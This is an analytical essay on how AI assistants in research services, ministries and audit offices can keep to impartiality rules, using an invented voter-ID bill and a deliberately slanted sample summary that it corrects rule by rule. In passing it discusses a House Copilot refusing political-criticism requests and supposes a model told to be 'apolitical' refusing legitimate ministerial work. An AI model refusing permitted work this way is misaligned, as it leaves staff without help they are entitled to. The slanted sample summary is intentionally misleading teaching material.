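# Impartiality standards for AI assistants in legislatures and civil services

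## Nonpartisan staff and the AI assistants they now use

Legislatures and governments employ permanent staff to supply analysis that politicians of every party can use. Research services such as the US Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the UK House of Commons Library answer questions and write briefings for all members of a legislature. Civil servants advise ministers and carry out the policies of whichever elected government is in office, and they stay in post when it changes. Audit offices such as the US Government Accountability Office and the UK National Audit Office examine how public bodies spend money and report their findings to the legislature. All these institutions have written rules on impartiality, which broadly means serving or describing competing political sides without favouring one.

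Much of this work is summary, which is difficult when the parties disagree about the subject. Suppose a bill would make voters show photo identification at the polling station. Its sponsor calls it a protection against fraud, and its opponents call it a barrier to voting. A research service has to describe the bill on one page that both sides will accept. It can write that the bill "would require voters to present photo identification", which neither side disputes, but it must also decide what else to include. If the page leaves out clause 9, which offers a free identity card, the bill will seem harsher than it is. It will seem milder than it is if the page leaves out clause 12, which lets officials turn away a voter whose photograph looks out of date.

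Staff have long made such choices themselves, with a colleague or manager reading the draft. A language model can now write that draft in seconds. Many legislatures and ministries have given their staff language models, and the CRS has tried using them to write first drafts of bill summaries.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could follow the ones it already has. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. If x stands for everything the model received at the start (the bill, say, and the request to summarize it), the probability of a summary made of tokens t₁ to tₙ is

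P(t₁ … tₙ | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

After the words "The bill would", a model might give "require" a probability of 0.5, "restrict" 0.05 and "protect" 0.03. Most products pick each word with some randomness, so the same request can produce "require" one time and "restrict" another. Each word also affects the probabilities of later words, so a loaded verb in the first sentence tends to make loaded wording more likely in the second.

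The probabilities come from training. A developer first runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The resulting program can continue text in the style of its sources, including party leaflets and opinion columns. It is not yet a reliable assistant, and developers have two main ways of turning it into one.

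Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. A research service could, for instance, fine-tune a model on ten thousand bills paired with its own staff's summaries, which would move the model's phrasing towards theirs. Reinforcement learning from scored outputs does not need worked examples. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a person or a second model (a grader model) scores each one. The developer then adjusts the parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. If the scorers reward two tidy paragraphs of equal length, one for each side, the model will produce more answers in that form, even on questions where the evidence is lopsided.

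A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written by whoever runs the tool, that the model receives before a user's request. It does not change the model's parameters. A parliament might instruct the model to use a bill's official title and to attribute every claim about the bill's effects to the person who made it. Staff can rewrite such instructions in an afternoon, which makes this the easiest of the methods. The model may still fail to follow them, and users often cannot see them.

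A parliament that buys a finished product leaves most of this to the vendor. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, one MP asked in the House of Commons on 26 February 2026 what progress there had been on shaping Microsoft's Copilot "to reflect Parliament's priorities, rather than Microsoft's". She called it the only AI that members may use. The reply was that talks with Microsoft were continuing and that the guidance to members relies on keeping "a human in the loop", meaning a person who checks the output. She had email sorting in mind, but her question seems to me to matter more for summaries, where the vendor's choices about tone and emphasis end up in the text.

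### What staff can use today

The widest measure of adoption comes from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organization of national parliaments. Its *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), which summarizes a May meeting in Rome of officials from 23 parliaments, gives a preliminary figure of some 88% of parliaments that report using AI. The figure comes from the survey behind the World e-Parliament Report, which the IPU published in November and which covers 118 chambers in 89 countries, as Rey (2026) notes in *Governance, Data, Technology*. "Using AI" can mean transcribing speeches, so 88% is not the share of parliaments where AI drafts analysis. The officials in Rome also described much informal, undeclared use by staff and members on personal accounts, which they called "shadow AI". A survey of institutions will probably miss much of this use.

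The standard AI tool at Westminster is Copilot Chat, a general-purpose chatbot. All officials and everyone else with a parliamentary account have it, so the Library's researchers have the same assistant as MPs' party aides. Nick Smith, who answers questions for the body that runs the Commons, told MPs in November 2025 that officials often used it to take minutes, summarize information and analyse data. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *House of Commons* (2025), adds that a pilot of the more advanced M365 Copilot had just ended. Trials of AI for processing written questions and retrieving information had not yet led to live use.

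Smith confirmed the general access in an April 2026 answer (Parallel Parliament, *Legislative Drafting*, 2026). That access extends to the Public Bill Office, whose staff help individual members draft bills and amendments. The Commons keeps no record of whether or when these staff use Copilot, so nobody can collect a year of machine-drafted briefings and check whether they favoured one party's bills over another's.

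UK ministries each approve their own tools. In June 2026 the Foreign Office had approved only Copilot, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026). The education ministry encouraged staff to use Copilot Chat and let a small number of technical staff use Anthropic's Claude, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Education* (2026).

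In January 2025 the government also announced a package of its own AI tools for civil servants, called Humphrey after the wily official in the television comedy *Yes Minister*. Consult sorts responses to public consultations into themes, and Parlex searches and analyses publicly available debates, parliamentary questions and committee materials. The minister Ian Murray told Parliament in October 2025 that the government had not trained a new model for Parlex. He described its purpose as supporting "policy development and parliamentary handling" (Parallel Parliament, *Government*, 2025). Handling means working out how members will receive a proposal and preparing ministers for their reaction. Civil servants ordinarily do this work, but a research service could not do it for ministers because it works for those same members.

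The European Parliament wants an AI platform on its own systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*, reported in July that the EPGenAI Hub would give members and staff access to models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral, starting in September at the earliest. The Parliament was still building it in early November, according to *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Hub is for sensitive work, and commercial chatbots will remain available for other work.

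About 2,100 of the Parliament's staff, roughly a fifth, already use AI every day. Officials have seen a sharp rise in AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that do not exist. In one case, an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong. Rules from 2024 require staff to label work that AI helped them write, but do not bind members. The Parliament may have to change its rules of procedure to extend the requirement to them.

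Chile's Chamber of Deputies is stricter. According to *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026), every institutional document there carries a colour-coded declaration of how far AI was involved, and nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source. These labels don't show whether a summary is fair, but they let someone find the machine-written summaries and test them, which Westminster's arrangement does not.

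In the United States, the House and the Senate approve AI tools separately. The House banned staff from using Copilot in 2024 and adopted it the next year, as Axios reported in *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). By June 2026 the House had also approved ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while the Senate had approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot but not Claude, according to Tews' interview in *Can Congress Use AI?* (2026). Each member decides how much their office may use AI, and some have banned it outright.

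In March 2026 the Senate allowed staff to use official Senate data in the three chatbots; earlier permissions had covered only non-sensitive data. A researcher who tracks approved tools told FedScoop, in *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*, that neither chamber publishes a list of them or the conditions for approval. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices still had no permission in September to use anything more advanced than chatbots.

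The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, and about half are in use, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The House's version of Copilot refuses requests to criticise a party, a politician or a political group. This rule is even-handed in a narrow sense, because it treats Democrats and Republicans alike. But it would suit a research service badly if it also blocked requests for the main objections to a party's bill, since reporting those objections is part of the job. The refusal quoted in the newspaper concerned tweets attacking a party, and Copilot may well answer a request for a list of objections.

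House guidance forbids staff to finalize legislation with a chatbot or give it constituents' personal information, but does not forbid machine-written summaries. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that began with garbled text, a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". A staff member had pasted the chatbot's answer into the public record. Using AI for the summary broke no House rule, and Luna saw nothing wrong with it.

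Luna's staff, like most people in Congress with access to these tools, work for a single member of one party. The adoption figures therefore mostly describe partisan offices and are weak evidence of how much research services rely on AI. However, research services will often receive what those offices produce and have to check it.

The institutions that do not run their own models also depend on a supplier. One parliament told the Rome meeting that its provider had switched off a model two weeks earlier, and that it had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. An impartiality test applies only to the model tested, so each replacement needs a new test.

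### Four tasks

Staff use the same chatbot for quite different jobs, and a draft can favour a side in a different way in each.

Summarizing a bill is the easiest task to check, because the whole source is one fixed text. The main risk is selection. Coverage is the share of a source's important provisions, speakers or arguments that a summary includes, and it can be high for the clauses that one side likes and low for the rest. The other risk is wording, because sponsors choose appealing titles. A model that writes "the Secure Ballot Bill would secure elections" presents the sponsor's hope as fact. A reader can catch both faults by comparing the summary with the bill, although deciding which provisions are important takes judgement.

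A debate summary has to represent speakers who contradict one another. Suppose 25 members speak for the voter identification bill and 15 against. A summary could give each side half the space, divide the space 25 to 15, or give each distinct argument one sentence however many members made it. All three methods are defensible, but they produce different summaries. A summary can also favor one side in subtler ways, such as by writing that supporters "explain" and opponents "claim", or by quoting the best speech on one side and an average one on the other. Attribution matters more here than in a bill summary, because a model that omits "the minister said" presents a contested statement as the institution's own.

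Consultation responses are also difficult to count. A ministry that asks the public about the same bill might get 10,000 replies, of which 6,000 are copies of one campaign's letter and 30 come from the officials who run polling stations. The campaign dominates a summary that counts replies but becomes a single entry in one that counts arguments. Neither method shows what the public thinks, because people choose whether to reply. Sorting replies into themes can also suggest agreement that does not exist, since a theme called "concerns about identification" could include both people who find the rule too strict and people who find it too lax.

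Drafting advice is the hardest case because there is no single source to check the draft against. A note that looks fair can still steer its reader by leaving out options, by the order in which it lists the rest, or by holding some to a higher standard of proof. What counts as steering also depends on the reader. The Senate's notice on Copilot, which FedScoop obtained, lists "summarizing information" and "preparing talking points" among its suggested uses. Talking points are supposed to favour someone, so an aide who writes one-sided ones for a senator is doing the job well, but a CRS analyst who sent the same page to every office would be breaking the rules.

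## Whom the adviser serves in a legislature, a ministry and an audit office

The CRS analyst and the senator's aide need different pages because they work for different people. Public bodies that claim to be impartial also differ in whom they serve. Legislative research staff serve members of every party at once. Civil servants serve the government of the day and must be able to serve its successor equally well. Auditors are independent of the bodies they examine and report what they find. An assistant that learned impartiality in one of these settings would make serious mistakes in the other two.

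### Research staff serve every member at once

*Navigating the complexity of impartiality in parliamentary research services* (2024) defines impartiality, roughly, as research staff setting aside their own opinions so that they can serve all political actors equally. The conference talk drew on interviews with staff in 12 Commonwealth countries. Research services tend to present the principle as straightforward, but the interviews revealed several tensions. For example, staff also write briefings that nobody has requested, so they have to decide which subjects deserve one.

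The House of Commons Library's *Parliamentary Research Handbook* (2017) describes two main kinds of work by Westminster's research services. It is a guide for officials in other parliaments, so it records good practice and does not bind anyone. Public briefings go to all members, give at least the views of the government and the leading opposition parties, and normally pass a formal review. Answers to enquiries go to one member in confidence, and often only the author checks them because deadlines are short. This confidential work is a large part of the job, as the Library answered more than 30,000 enquiries in 2015.

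The rules for confidential answers are looser. If a member wants only the arguments in favour of a policy, staff may supply only those, although they may add the counter-arguments to help the member in a debate. They must base everything in the answer on fact or attribute it clearly, avoid seeming to share the member's views, and state the question that the member asked. They include the question because the member may pass the answer to a newspaper, and a page of arguments for one side looks much less partisan if it opens with "You asked for the arguments in favour of the bill".

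A reader cannot tell from a page of arguments for a bill whether its author is impartial. The author is impartial if an opponent who asks for the arguments against the bill gets an answer of the same depth and quality. Checking for this even-handedness requires at least two answers.

Staff must also keep the two members' requests apart. The Library's researchers may reuse an old answer, but may not reveal who asked for it, even to other members. The CRS went further in a leaked 2015 policy statement (Government Executive, 2015). It argued that confidentiality lets members explore controversial ideas without fear of political attack. Even when a member has published a CRS memo, staff may not give copies to anyone else in Congress. They must write a new memo, without confirming that the CRS wrote the first. A critic at the Federation of American Scientists called this overkill.

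Staff who draft committee reports work under a different rule. A select committee has members from several parties, and its report presents the view they have agreed on. Staff should base their drafts on the evidence, but according to the House of Commons Library's handbook, their job is ultimately to help the committee present its views as effectively as possible, even where those views "appear to contradict evidence or specialist advice". This is hard to reconcile with a later chapter, which says a committee's conclusions on a bill should be evidence-based. Staff can follow both by first showing members the evidence and then drafting what the members decide. An assistant should point out an unsupported conclusion to the person drafting the report but not quietly rewrite it, because the committee, not its staff, will have to defend the conclusion.

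### Civil servants serve one government at a time

The UK's rules are in *The Civil Service code*, whose current text dates from March 2015. It defines objectivity as "basing your advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence". It defines impartiality as judging each case only on its merits and serving governments of different political persuasions equally well.

A research service owes equal treatment to all current members of the legislature, while a civil servant owes it to successive governments. An official who spends four years helping one party introduce voter identification must be ready to spend the next four helping another party abolish it. The definition does not require that official to give the opposition's arguments equal space while doing this work.

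Parliament put this duty into law in the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, under which the civil service code must require civil servants to assist the administration of the time "whatever its political complexion". The code also requires officials to keep the confidence of current ministers while making sure that they could build the same relationship with a future government. They may not mislead ministers or Parliament, use official resources for party purposes, or ignore inconvenient facts when giving advice. Once ministers have made a decision, officials may not frustrate it by declining to act on it.

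It is uncertain how firmly these limits hold. In a lecture at University College London, which ukcivilservant transcribed in *Could the Civil Service Restrain a Populist, Anti-Democratic Government?*, Ben Yong argued that responsiveness to current ministers is the primary duty. He said this duty is qualified by the other values in the code and by what he calls constrained partisanship, the idea that officials who support one government too warmly may lose the trust of the next. But he expects ministers to win when these principles conflict. In a case over the Rwanda asylum law, a judge had read the code in the light of ministerial responsibility, the doctrine that ministers decide policy and answer to Parliament for it. This is one lawyer's reading, but it bears on how a ministry's assistant should behave. The code requires a note to the minister to include the inconvenient fact, but does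 not settle how hard the adviser should press the point after the minister has read it and moved on.

The code also exempts special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, from its requirements of objectivity and impartiality. They must still follow the rest of it, including the ban on deceiving people. A civil servant and a special adviser in the same private office can therefore be entitled to different answers to the same request from the same chatbot.

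In the Australian Public Service Commission's *APS Values* (2024), "Impartial" means that the public service is apolitical and gives the government advice that is "frank, honest, timely and based on the best available evidence". The UK code puts evidence under objectivity, but Australia makes it part of impartiality and uses the word "objective" under a separate value, commitment to service. If a developer wrote a rubric (a list of scored criteria) from each country's definition of "impartial" alone, the Australian one would mostly measure the use of evidence and the British one equal service.

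The Australian definition does not state that officials serve whichever party governs. In a response to proposed new wording, the Institute of Public Administration Australia (IPAA, 2019) called "non-partisan" a more appropriate term than "apolitical" and suggested adding that officials serve "the elected Government whatever its colour". The definition kept "apolitical". This choice of word could affect a model more than a person. Helping a minister defend a contested bill is political work but not party work, and a model instructed to be apolitical might refuse to do it.

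### Auditors decide for themselves what to report

A member can order a memo from a research service and a minister can order advice from an official, but neither can order a finding from an auditor. INTOSAI, the worldwide organization of national audit offices, sets out this principle in its *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), where SAI stands for supreme audit institution. Auditors should choose subjects, carry out audits and write reports without direction from the legislature or the executive. They may accept a request for an audit, but they decide what the report contains, and they have both a right and an obligation to report. They should also stay out of the management of the bodies they audit and avoid close relationships with them. These are ideals, and INTOSAI acknowledges in the declaration that no audit office meets all its provisions.

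UK law protects the independence of the Comptroller and Auditor General, who runs the National Audit Office. Under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the prime minister needs the agreement of the chair of the Commons Committee of Public Accounts before asking the House to support a candidate. The holder serves a single ten-year term and so has no reappointment to worry about. The Act also gives the auditor complete discretion over whether and how to examine a body's use of resources. The auditor must consider the committee's proposals but need not follow them.

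This freedom has a limit that the other advisers do not share. The *National Audit Act 1983* lets the Comptroller examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources, but not question the merits of its policy objectives. Similarly, under INTOSAI's declaration, audit offices examine how governments carry out policy, but do not audit the policy itself unless a law specifically requires it.

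The Queensland Audit Office's *Auditing government policy* (2026) says the reason is to keep the auditor out of political debate, and gives an example. A government promises to cut serious crime by 10 per cent in five years. It will hire more police and build five large stations, partly with money from selling small country stations. The auditor would not comment on whether cutting crime is the right goal, whether the money should have gone to health instead, or whether to sell the stations. The auditor might well comment on whether evidence supports the 10 per cent target, whether crime fell by that much, and whether the state got value for money from the sale.

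### "Set out the case for this bill"

Suppose the government has introduced the voter identification bill, and the police recorded seven cases of people voting under someone else's name at the last election. A user asks an assistant to "set out the case for this bill".

If the user is a researcher writing a public briefing, the answer should attribute the government's case to ministers, as in "Ministers argue that the bill would stop people voting under another person's name." It should also include the main objections, the police figure, the free identity card in clause 9 and the power in clause 12 to turn voters away, because the readers include members who will vote against the bill, even though the user asked only for the case in favour. The House of Commons Library's handbook notes that all sides need to know the arguments they will face, sometimes even when they have not asked.

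The same researcher may be answering one member in confidence. The page can then open with the question and give only supporting arguments, each with its source. Whether to include the police figure of seven cases is a matter of judgement. "The minister says that this kind of fraud is widespread" meets the rule because it is attributed, but if the member repeats it in the chamber, the other side will cite the police figure within minutes. A good answer would include the figure to protect the member. If the user is instead drafting a report for a committee that has decided to back the bill, the text should speak for the committee ("We support the bill") and give its reasons as persuasively as the members will agree to.

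In the ministry, the correct answer depends on whether the minister has decided. Before the decision, an official should set out the strongest reasons for the bill together with the seven cases, the cost of the free cards and other ways of preventing fraud, because the code requires an accurate account of the options and the facts. A note that made only the case in favour would fail the minister, who needs to hear the bill's weak points in private.

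After the decision, a ministry's job includes making the public case for it. The Cabinet Office's *Guide to making legislation* (2013) covers the work of the teams that take a government bill from its first bid for parliamentary time to Royal Assent. A ministry can state in its own voice that the bill will make it harder to vote under another person's name, and it need not give the opposition equal space. But it must not imply that such fraud is common. The Government Communication Service's *Propriety & Ethics Guidance for Government Communicators* requires balanced and objective explanations of government decisions and rules out attacks on groups that oppose them.

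Some critics think this public role already damages the civil service. Democratic Audit's *The requirement for civil servants to “promote” government policy has inevitably led to the perception of partisanship* (2015) argued that the UK's guidance for press officers creates an expectation that they will support the government unreservedly, however contentious the policy. If so, an assistant could follow a ministry's rules exactly and still produce text that the public reads as partisan.

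What officials may do for a minister also depends on the date. Before the UK's elections in May 2016, officials were told to treat information requests from different parties even-handedly, and nobody was to ask them for new arguments to use in campaign debates, according to Civil Service World's *Civil servants get fresh guidance ahead of May 5 elections*. In 2024, the special rules for the general election took effect at 00:01 on 25 May, according to the *General election guidance 2024*. Under rules like those of 2016, a minister's request for new arguments in favour of the bill could become improper as soon as the rules took effect.

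In the audit office, the assistant should not write the case. Whether voters ought to show identification is a question about the merits of a policy objective. The request also comes too early, because performance audits in Queensland normally begin only after the government has made its decision and started to carry it out. The assistant can explain this and offer material the office already has, such as findings from an earlier audit of another identity card scheme. Two years after the bill becomes law, the assistant could help an auditor establish how many people without identification received the free card, what each card cost, and whether the ministry had sound evidence for its estimates.

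### What the assistant has to know

These answers differ because of facts that are not in the request or the bill. The assistant needs to know the user's institution and role, who will read the text, and whether the government has already decided. During an election period, it also needs to know the date.

An institution can use a system prompt to give the assistant some information about whom it serves. At Westminster, the account alone reveals little about the user's role, since the Library's researchers and MPs' party aides use the same Copilot. Even a correct job title is not always enough, because one researcher may write a public briefing in the morning and a confidential answer in the afternoon.

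Human researchers deal with this by asking. The House of Commons Library's handbook suggests that staff find out what an answer is for, and stop asking if the member seems uncomfortable or in a hurry. A model could do the same with one question: "Is this for one member, or for a briefing that everyone will see?" A false answer does little harm in a research service, because any member is entitled to a one-sided answer in confidence. It is more serious in a ministry, where a civil servant who claimed to be a special adviser could obtain party material that the code forbids.

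When the assistant answers one member, it should also not know, or at least not use, what another member has asked. If it remembers conversations across accounts, one member's request for the weaknesses in a bill could shape the answer that the bill's sponsor receives an hour later. A researcher who handled both requests would keep the first confidential, and a shared assistant needs a technical barrier to do the same.

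### Would a single default do?

A buyer for several public bodies could reasonably object that this is too complicated. One assistant that always gave both sides, with sources, would be cheaper to buy and easier to test. It would also be harder to misuse, because nobody could get propaganda from it by claiming to work for a minister. A member who wanted only the arguments in favour could delete the others.

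Legislatures, ministries and audit offices share many rules, and one default could cover these: an assistant should not invent facts, present a politician's claim as established, or write party attacks. Even these rules have exceptions, since a special adviser may want a party attack and a committee may reach a conclusion that its evidence does not support.

Beyond that common part, how badly the default fails depends on the institution. In a research service, a member loses a few minutes deleting the extra arguments, which may prove useful. The failure is more serious in a ministry. A minister who has to open the debate on the bill needs a speech in its favour, and an official who supplied an even-handed essay would not be serving the government to the best of their ability, as the code requires. The assistant would fail the next government in the same way, but treating both governments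 equally would not excuse the failure.

An audit office errs if it discusses whether the bill deserves to pass, even if it presents both sides fairly, because the law tells the auditor not to address the bill's merits.

Some laws already treat public employees differently for this kind of reason. Public officials in the Australian state of Victoria must give the government frank, impartial and timely advice, but the Victorian Public Sector Commission notes that this duty does not apply to employees of "special bodies". The UK's exemption for special advisers is another example. Both are hard to reconcile with a single rule for all public employees, though neither shows how many settings an assistant would need.

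The buyer's strongest argument, about misuse, mainly concerns who sets the assistant's role. If the institution sets that role for each group of accounts, a user cannot get a minister's speech just by asking for one. A both-sides answer with sources is then still a sensible fallback for a legislature or ministry when the assistant does not know whom it is serving, because the user can trim it. An audit office needs a different fallback, in which the assistant declines to argue either side and offers the office's published findings.

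## The written rules for impartial analysis and how to check them

Research services, ministries and audit offices serve different people but share many rules for writing. The fullest list is the chapter on techniques for impartiality in the House of Commons Library's 2017 handbook. The chapter acknowledges that work in such a political setting will probably never look completely impartial to every user. It therefore presents the techniques as ways for staff to show that they support members of every party. Most of them affect the text in visible ways, so a second person can check whether the author, or a language model, has followed them.

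It is unclear whether the House of Commons Library has revised the handbook since 2017. Its current public rules are in its *Editorial policy*, which is much less specific and does not mention the handbook. Briefings on controversial topics "often include a variety of views and sources", and the authors and the Director of Research decide what to include or omit. The policy gives no advice on adjectives, quotations or the choice of dates, so it hardly replaces the older techniques.

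The policy covers AI. Library staff research, draft and review everything the Library publishes, but they sometimes use AI tools to find information, refine drafts or improve accessibility. A tool that refines a draft could change "would require" to "would force", so the rules on wording matter even when a person wrote the first version.

### An invented bill and a bad summary of it

The rules are easier to follow with a text to correct. The voter identification bill in the earlier examples had only the clauses that each point needed. From here on the bill is American, still invented, and has four provisions:

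1. A voter must show photo identification to cast an ordinary ballot in person.
2. States must give a free identity card to any registered voter who asks for one.
3. A voter without identification may cast a provisional ballot. Officials set it aside and count it if the voter shows identification at an election office within three days.
4. The bill provides $30 million in funding for the cards and the election offices.

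Current law in this example requires voters only to sign the register. Police recorded seven cases of people voting under someone else's name at the last election, four at the one before it and nine at the one before that.

Suppose an assistant summarizes the bill like this:

> The bill finally tackles rampant voter fraud by making everyone show photo identification at the polls, which will restore trust in elections. Critics claim it would disenfranchise millions, but fraud has soared by 75 per cent and experts back the change.

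Parts of the summary are true. The bill requires identification, some people criticise it, and a rise from four cases to seven is 75 per cent. A check for false statements alone would miss much of what is wrong with it.

### Correcting the summary rule by rule

The House of Commons Library tells its readers to use careful, unemotive and respectful language and to avoid "finally", "rampant" and "soared". It also warns against phrases such as "the most important" and "the origin of the problem", which sound neutral but often imply an answer to a contested question. When a policy seems to have little evidence behind it, staff should question it rather than condemn it. They can write that there is evidence to suggest the proposal will not work, but not that it is unjustified.

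A program with a list of loaded words would catch "rampant". It would have more trouble with "disenfranchise", which plainly describes a law that takes the vote away from prisoners but is an accusation when a critic uses it about this bill. It would also have to ignore quotations, because the Library allows emotional language in those.

Staff should also make their work useful to all the members who will use it. The summary covers only one of the four provisions, which hurts both sides. A supporter who relied on it could not say what happens to people without identification, because the answer is in the provisions on free cards and provisional ballots. An opponent might attack the bill for offering those people nothing, and the sponsor would then read out provisions 2 and 3. Adding the missing provisions would correct the summary.

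The next rule is to give "reasonable weight to different points of view". The summary contains six words on the critics' view, followed by a reply on the sponsor's behalf. The Library suggests considering pressure groups, academics and businesses as well as the main parties. For this bill, the officials who would have to handle the provisional ballots are an obvious addition. Staff must also leave some views out, because a briefing with all of them would be long and confusing. A fairer version might give the sponsor's and the opponents' main arguments in a sentence each.

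The summary also presents the sponsor's prediction, "which will restore trust in elections", as a fact. In briefings on legislation, the Library wants every comment attributed to the person or group that made it, with a reference. Staff should usually paraphrase to keep briefings short, but quote when it matters exactly who said what, or when the source is ambiguous and a paraphrase might misrepresent it.

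The sentence about critics shows why a paraphrase can be risky. Suppose its source is a campaign group that said millions of voters have no photo identification. Saying that they would all lose their vote is a different claim, since some would get the free card and others would return within three days. The assistant has made the group's claim more extreme and so easier to dismiss. Quoting the group, rather than just naming it, would fix this.

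The phrase "experts back the change" doesn't identify the experts. The Library asks staff to use a range of reputable evidence, take particular care over people with a vested interest, and give references that let a reader verify every statement. It also suggests that staff who have relied heavily on two or three sources ask whether they could justify the choice if someone complained. Suppose the phrase is based on two reports from one think tank that campaigned for the bill. A program that counted reports would find two sources, but a researcher would treat them as one source with an interest in the outcome. The researcher could either name the think tank and its position or drop the phrase.

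Staff should separate fact from opinion where they can. The Library values opinion as long as readers can recognize it as opinion. The bill's photo identification requirement is a fact that anyone can check in provision 1, while the claim that it would deter fraud is an opinion. Some sentences contain both. "The free card removes the barrier to voting" combines the fact that the card costs nothing with the opinion that cost was the only barrier. An opponent would reply that getting the card may take a day off work.

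The claim about trust is also a conclusion without evidence. Institutions disagree about whether an impartial analyst should reach conclusions. The Library accepts those that strong evidence supports and urges more caution when the subject is controversial. An analyst would have to remove the claim under either view.

The figure of 75 per cent is correct but misleading. It compares the last election with the one before, which had the fewest cases of the three. Compared with the earliest of the three, cases fell from nine to seven, or 22 per cent. The Library warns that different start or end dates can produce very different pictures, and that words such as "typical", "average" and "significant" need care. With numbers this small, it is better to give all three counts than any percentage. The summary should also describe the cases as recorded cases, because supporters of the bill can fairly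 object that the police know only about cases that someone reported or detected.

The last technique is peer review by a colleague or, if time and confidentiality permit, by outside experts. The House of Lords Library requires every published briefing to pass a review that considers impartiality. Outside experts often have political views or interests, so the author should keep control of the text and ask them mainly about errors, missing viewpoints and better sources. The Library suggests that reviewers who are short of time give priority to front pages, summaries, impartiality and balance, since mistakes in these do particular damage to a researcher's reputation.

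The Library's checklist for reviewers has only three lines on impartiality. The text should avoid emotional or opinionated language outside quotations, give a range of viewpoints, and support any conclusions with good evidence. The bad summary fails on language and conclusions, but a hurried reviewer might pass it on viewpoints because it mentions the critics.

After all these corrections, the summary could read:

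> The bill would require voters to show photo identification to cast an ordinary ballot in person. Current law requires them only to sign the register. Voters could get a free identity card. Those without identification could cast a provisional ballot, which would count if they showed identification within three days. The bill provides $30 million. Its sponsor says it would deter people from voting under another person's name. Opponents say some eligible voters would fail to get a card or to return in time. The police recorded nine, four and seven cases of voter impersonation at the last three elections.

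This version is about 100 words long, and the faulty one was 41. With a 41-word limit, the author would have to drop provisions, arguments or figures, and the chapter has no rule for which to drop first. The author also has to choose where to put the police figures. They come last here because they would read as a rebuttal directly after the sponsor's argument, but some readers may now think they support the opponents.

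### How the CRS describes a bill

A CRS bill summary would stop after the fourth sentence, because it covers the bill, not the argument about it. The Library of Congress, the parent body of the CRS, described how these summaries are written in 2009 on THOMAS, its former legislation website. When a member introduces a bill, CRS analysts write an abstract that objectively describes its most significant provisions in about 250 words or fewer. Once a committee has reported the bill or a chamber has passed it, they write a fuller digest of its effect on programmes and current law. They write another after each major action and a final one if the bill becomes law.

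The approach seems to have changed little. In the Library of Congress' *A Congress.gov Interview with Barbara Perkins, Head, Legislative Analysis and Services Section* (May 2024), Perkins, whose section writes the summaries, said that analysts work out what a bill does and describe its major points in plain English. She wanted the summaries to serve the general public as well as Congress.

Each summary has a label with the date and the version of the bill, such as "Passed House, amended", to guard against the common error of relying on an outdated summary. If the Senate cut the period in provision 3 from three days to one, a summary of the original bill would become wrong. A program can check the label against the latest version of the text.

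The style is dry. A CRS summary on GovInfo of a bill from 2013 or 2014 starts its sentences with verbs such as "Requires" and "Sets forth". One sentence describes a requirement that agency heads submit monthly reports on the rules they expect to complete within a year. It doesn't use the word "transparency", as supporters might, or "red tape", as opponents might. In the same style, provision 1 becomes "Requires a voter to show photo identification to cast an ordinary ballot in person."

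A bill's effect on current law is harder to describe because the description also requires the text of that law. American bills often amend an existing statute by changing particular words, for example by striking out "signature" and inserting "signature and photo identification". A model given only the bill may lack the current rules for voters and describe the change incorrectly, such as by writing that identification would replace the signature when the bill keeps both. Tests of this convention therefore have to supply the existing law as well as the bill.

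Even a pure description involves choices, since a 250-word summary of a 900-page bill must leave most of it out. The text may also be ambiguous. *Understanding Federal Legislation* (Killion, 2021), a CRS guide to reading bills, notes that members may later debate and interpret what a drafter meant by a provision, and that agencies may have to work out its meaning once the bill is law.

Provision 3 has this problem because it gives voters three days to show identification but does not specify when they begin. Someone who votes ten days early would have 13 days if the period begins on election day, but only three if it begins when they vote. An analyst who wrote "within three days of the election" would have chosen the more generous reading, which makes the bill look milder than it may turn out to be. It is safer to write "within three days" and, if there is room, to add that the bill does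 not define the starting point.

### Audit rules on evidence and the right of reply

Audit offices have stricter rules than research services, perhaps because their reports criticise named bodies. US auditors follow the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book. The current edition (2024) applies to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

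The Library asks for reputable sources, but GAO's *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, also compares kinds of evidence. Under these standards, original documents are generally more reliable than copies, auditors' own observations are more reliable than what they learn indirectly, and a knowledgeable, unbiased third party is a better source than the managers of the audited body. Auditors should not support findings with insufficient or inappropriate evidence. They must also keep records detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work and the evidence behind its conclusions. This record-keeping rule suggests a good test for a machine-written summary, which is whether a stranger given the summary and its sources can trace each statement.

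The GAO also defines significance, which is relevant to choosing the provisions a summary should include. Significance is the relative importance of a matter in its context, and the factors include the matter's size, nature, relevance and effect on the programme, and the needs of an objective and informed third party. The $30 million in the example is a trivial amount in a national budget, but its effect on the programme could be crucial, because states that run out of money may be slow to issue the cards. The GAO leaves the weighing of such factors to professional judgement.

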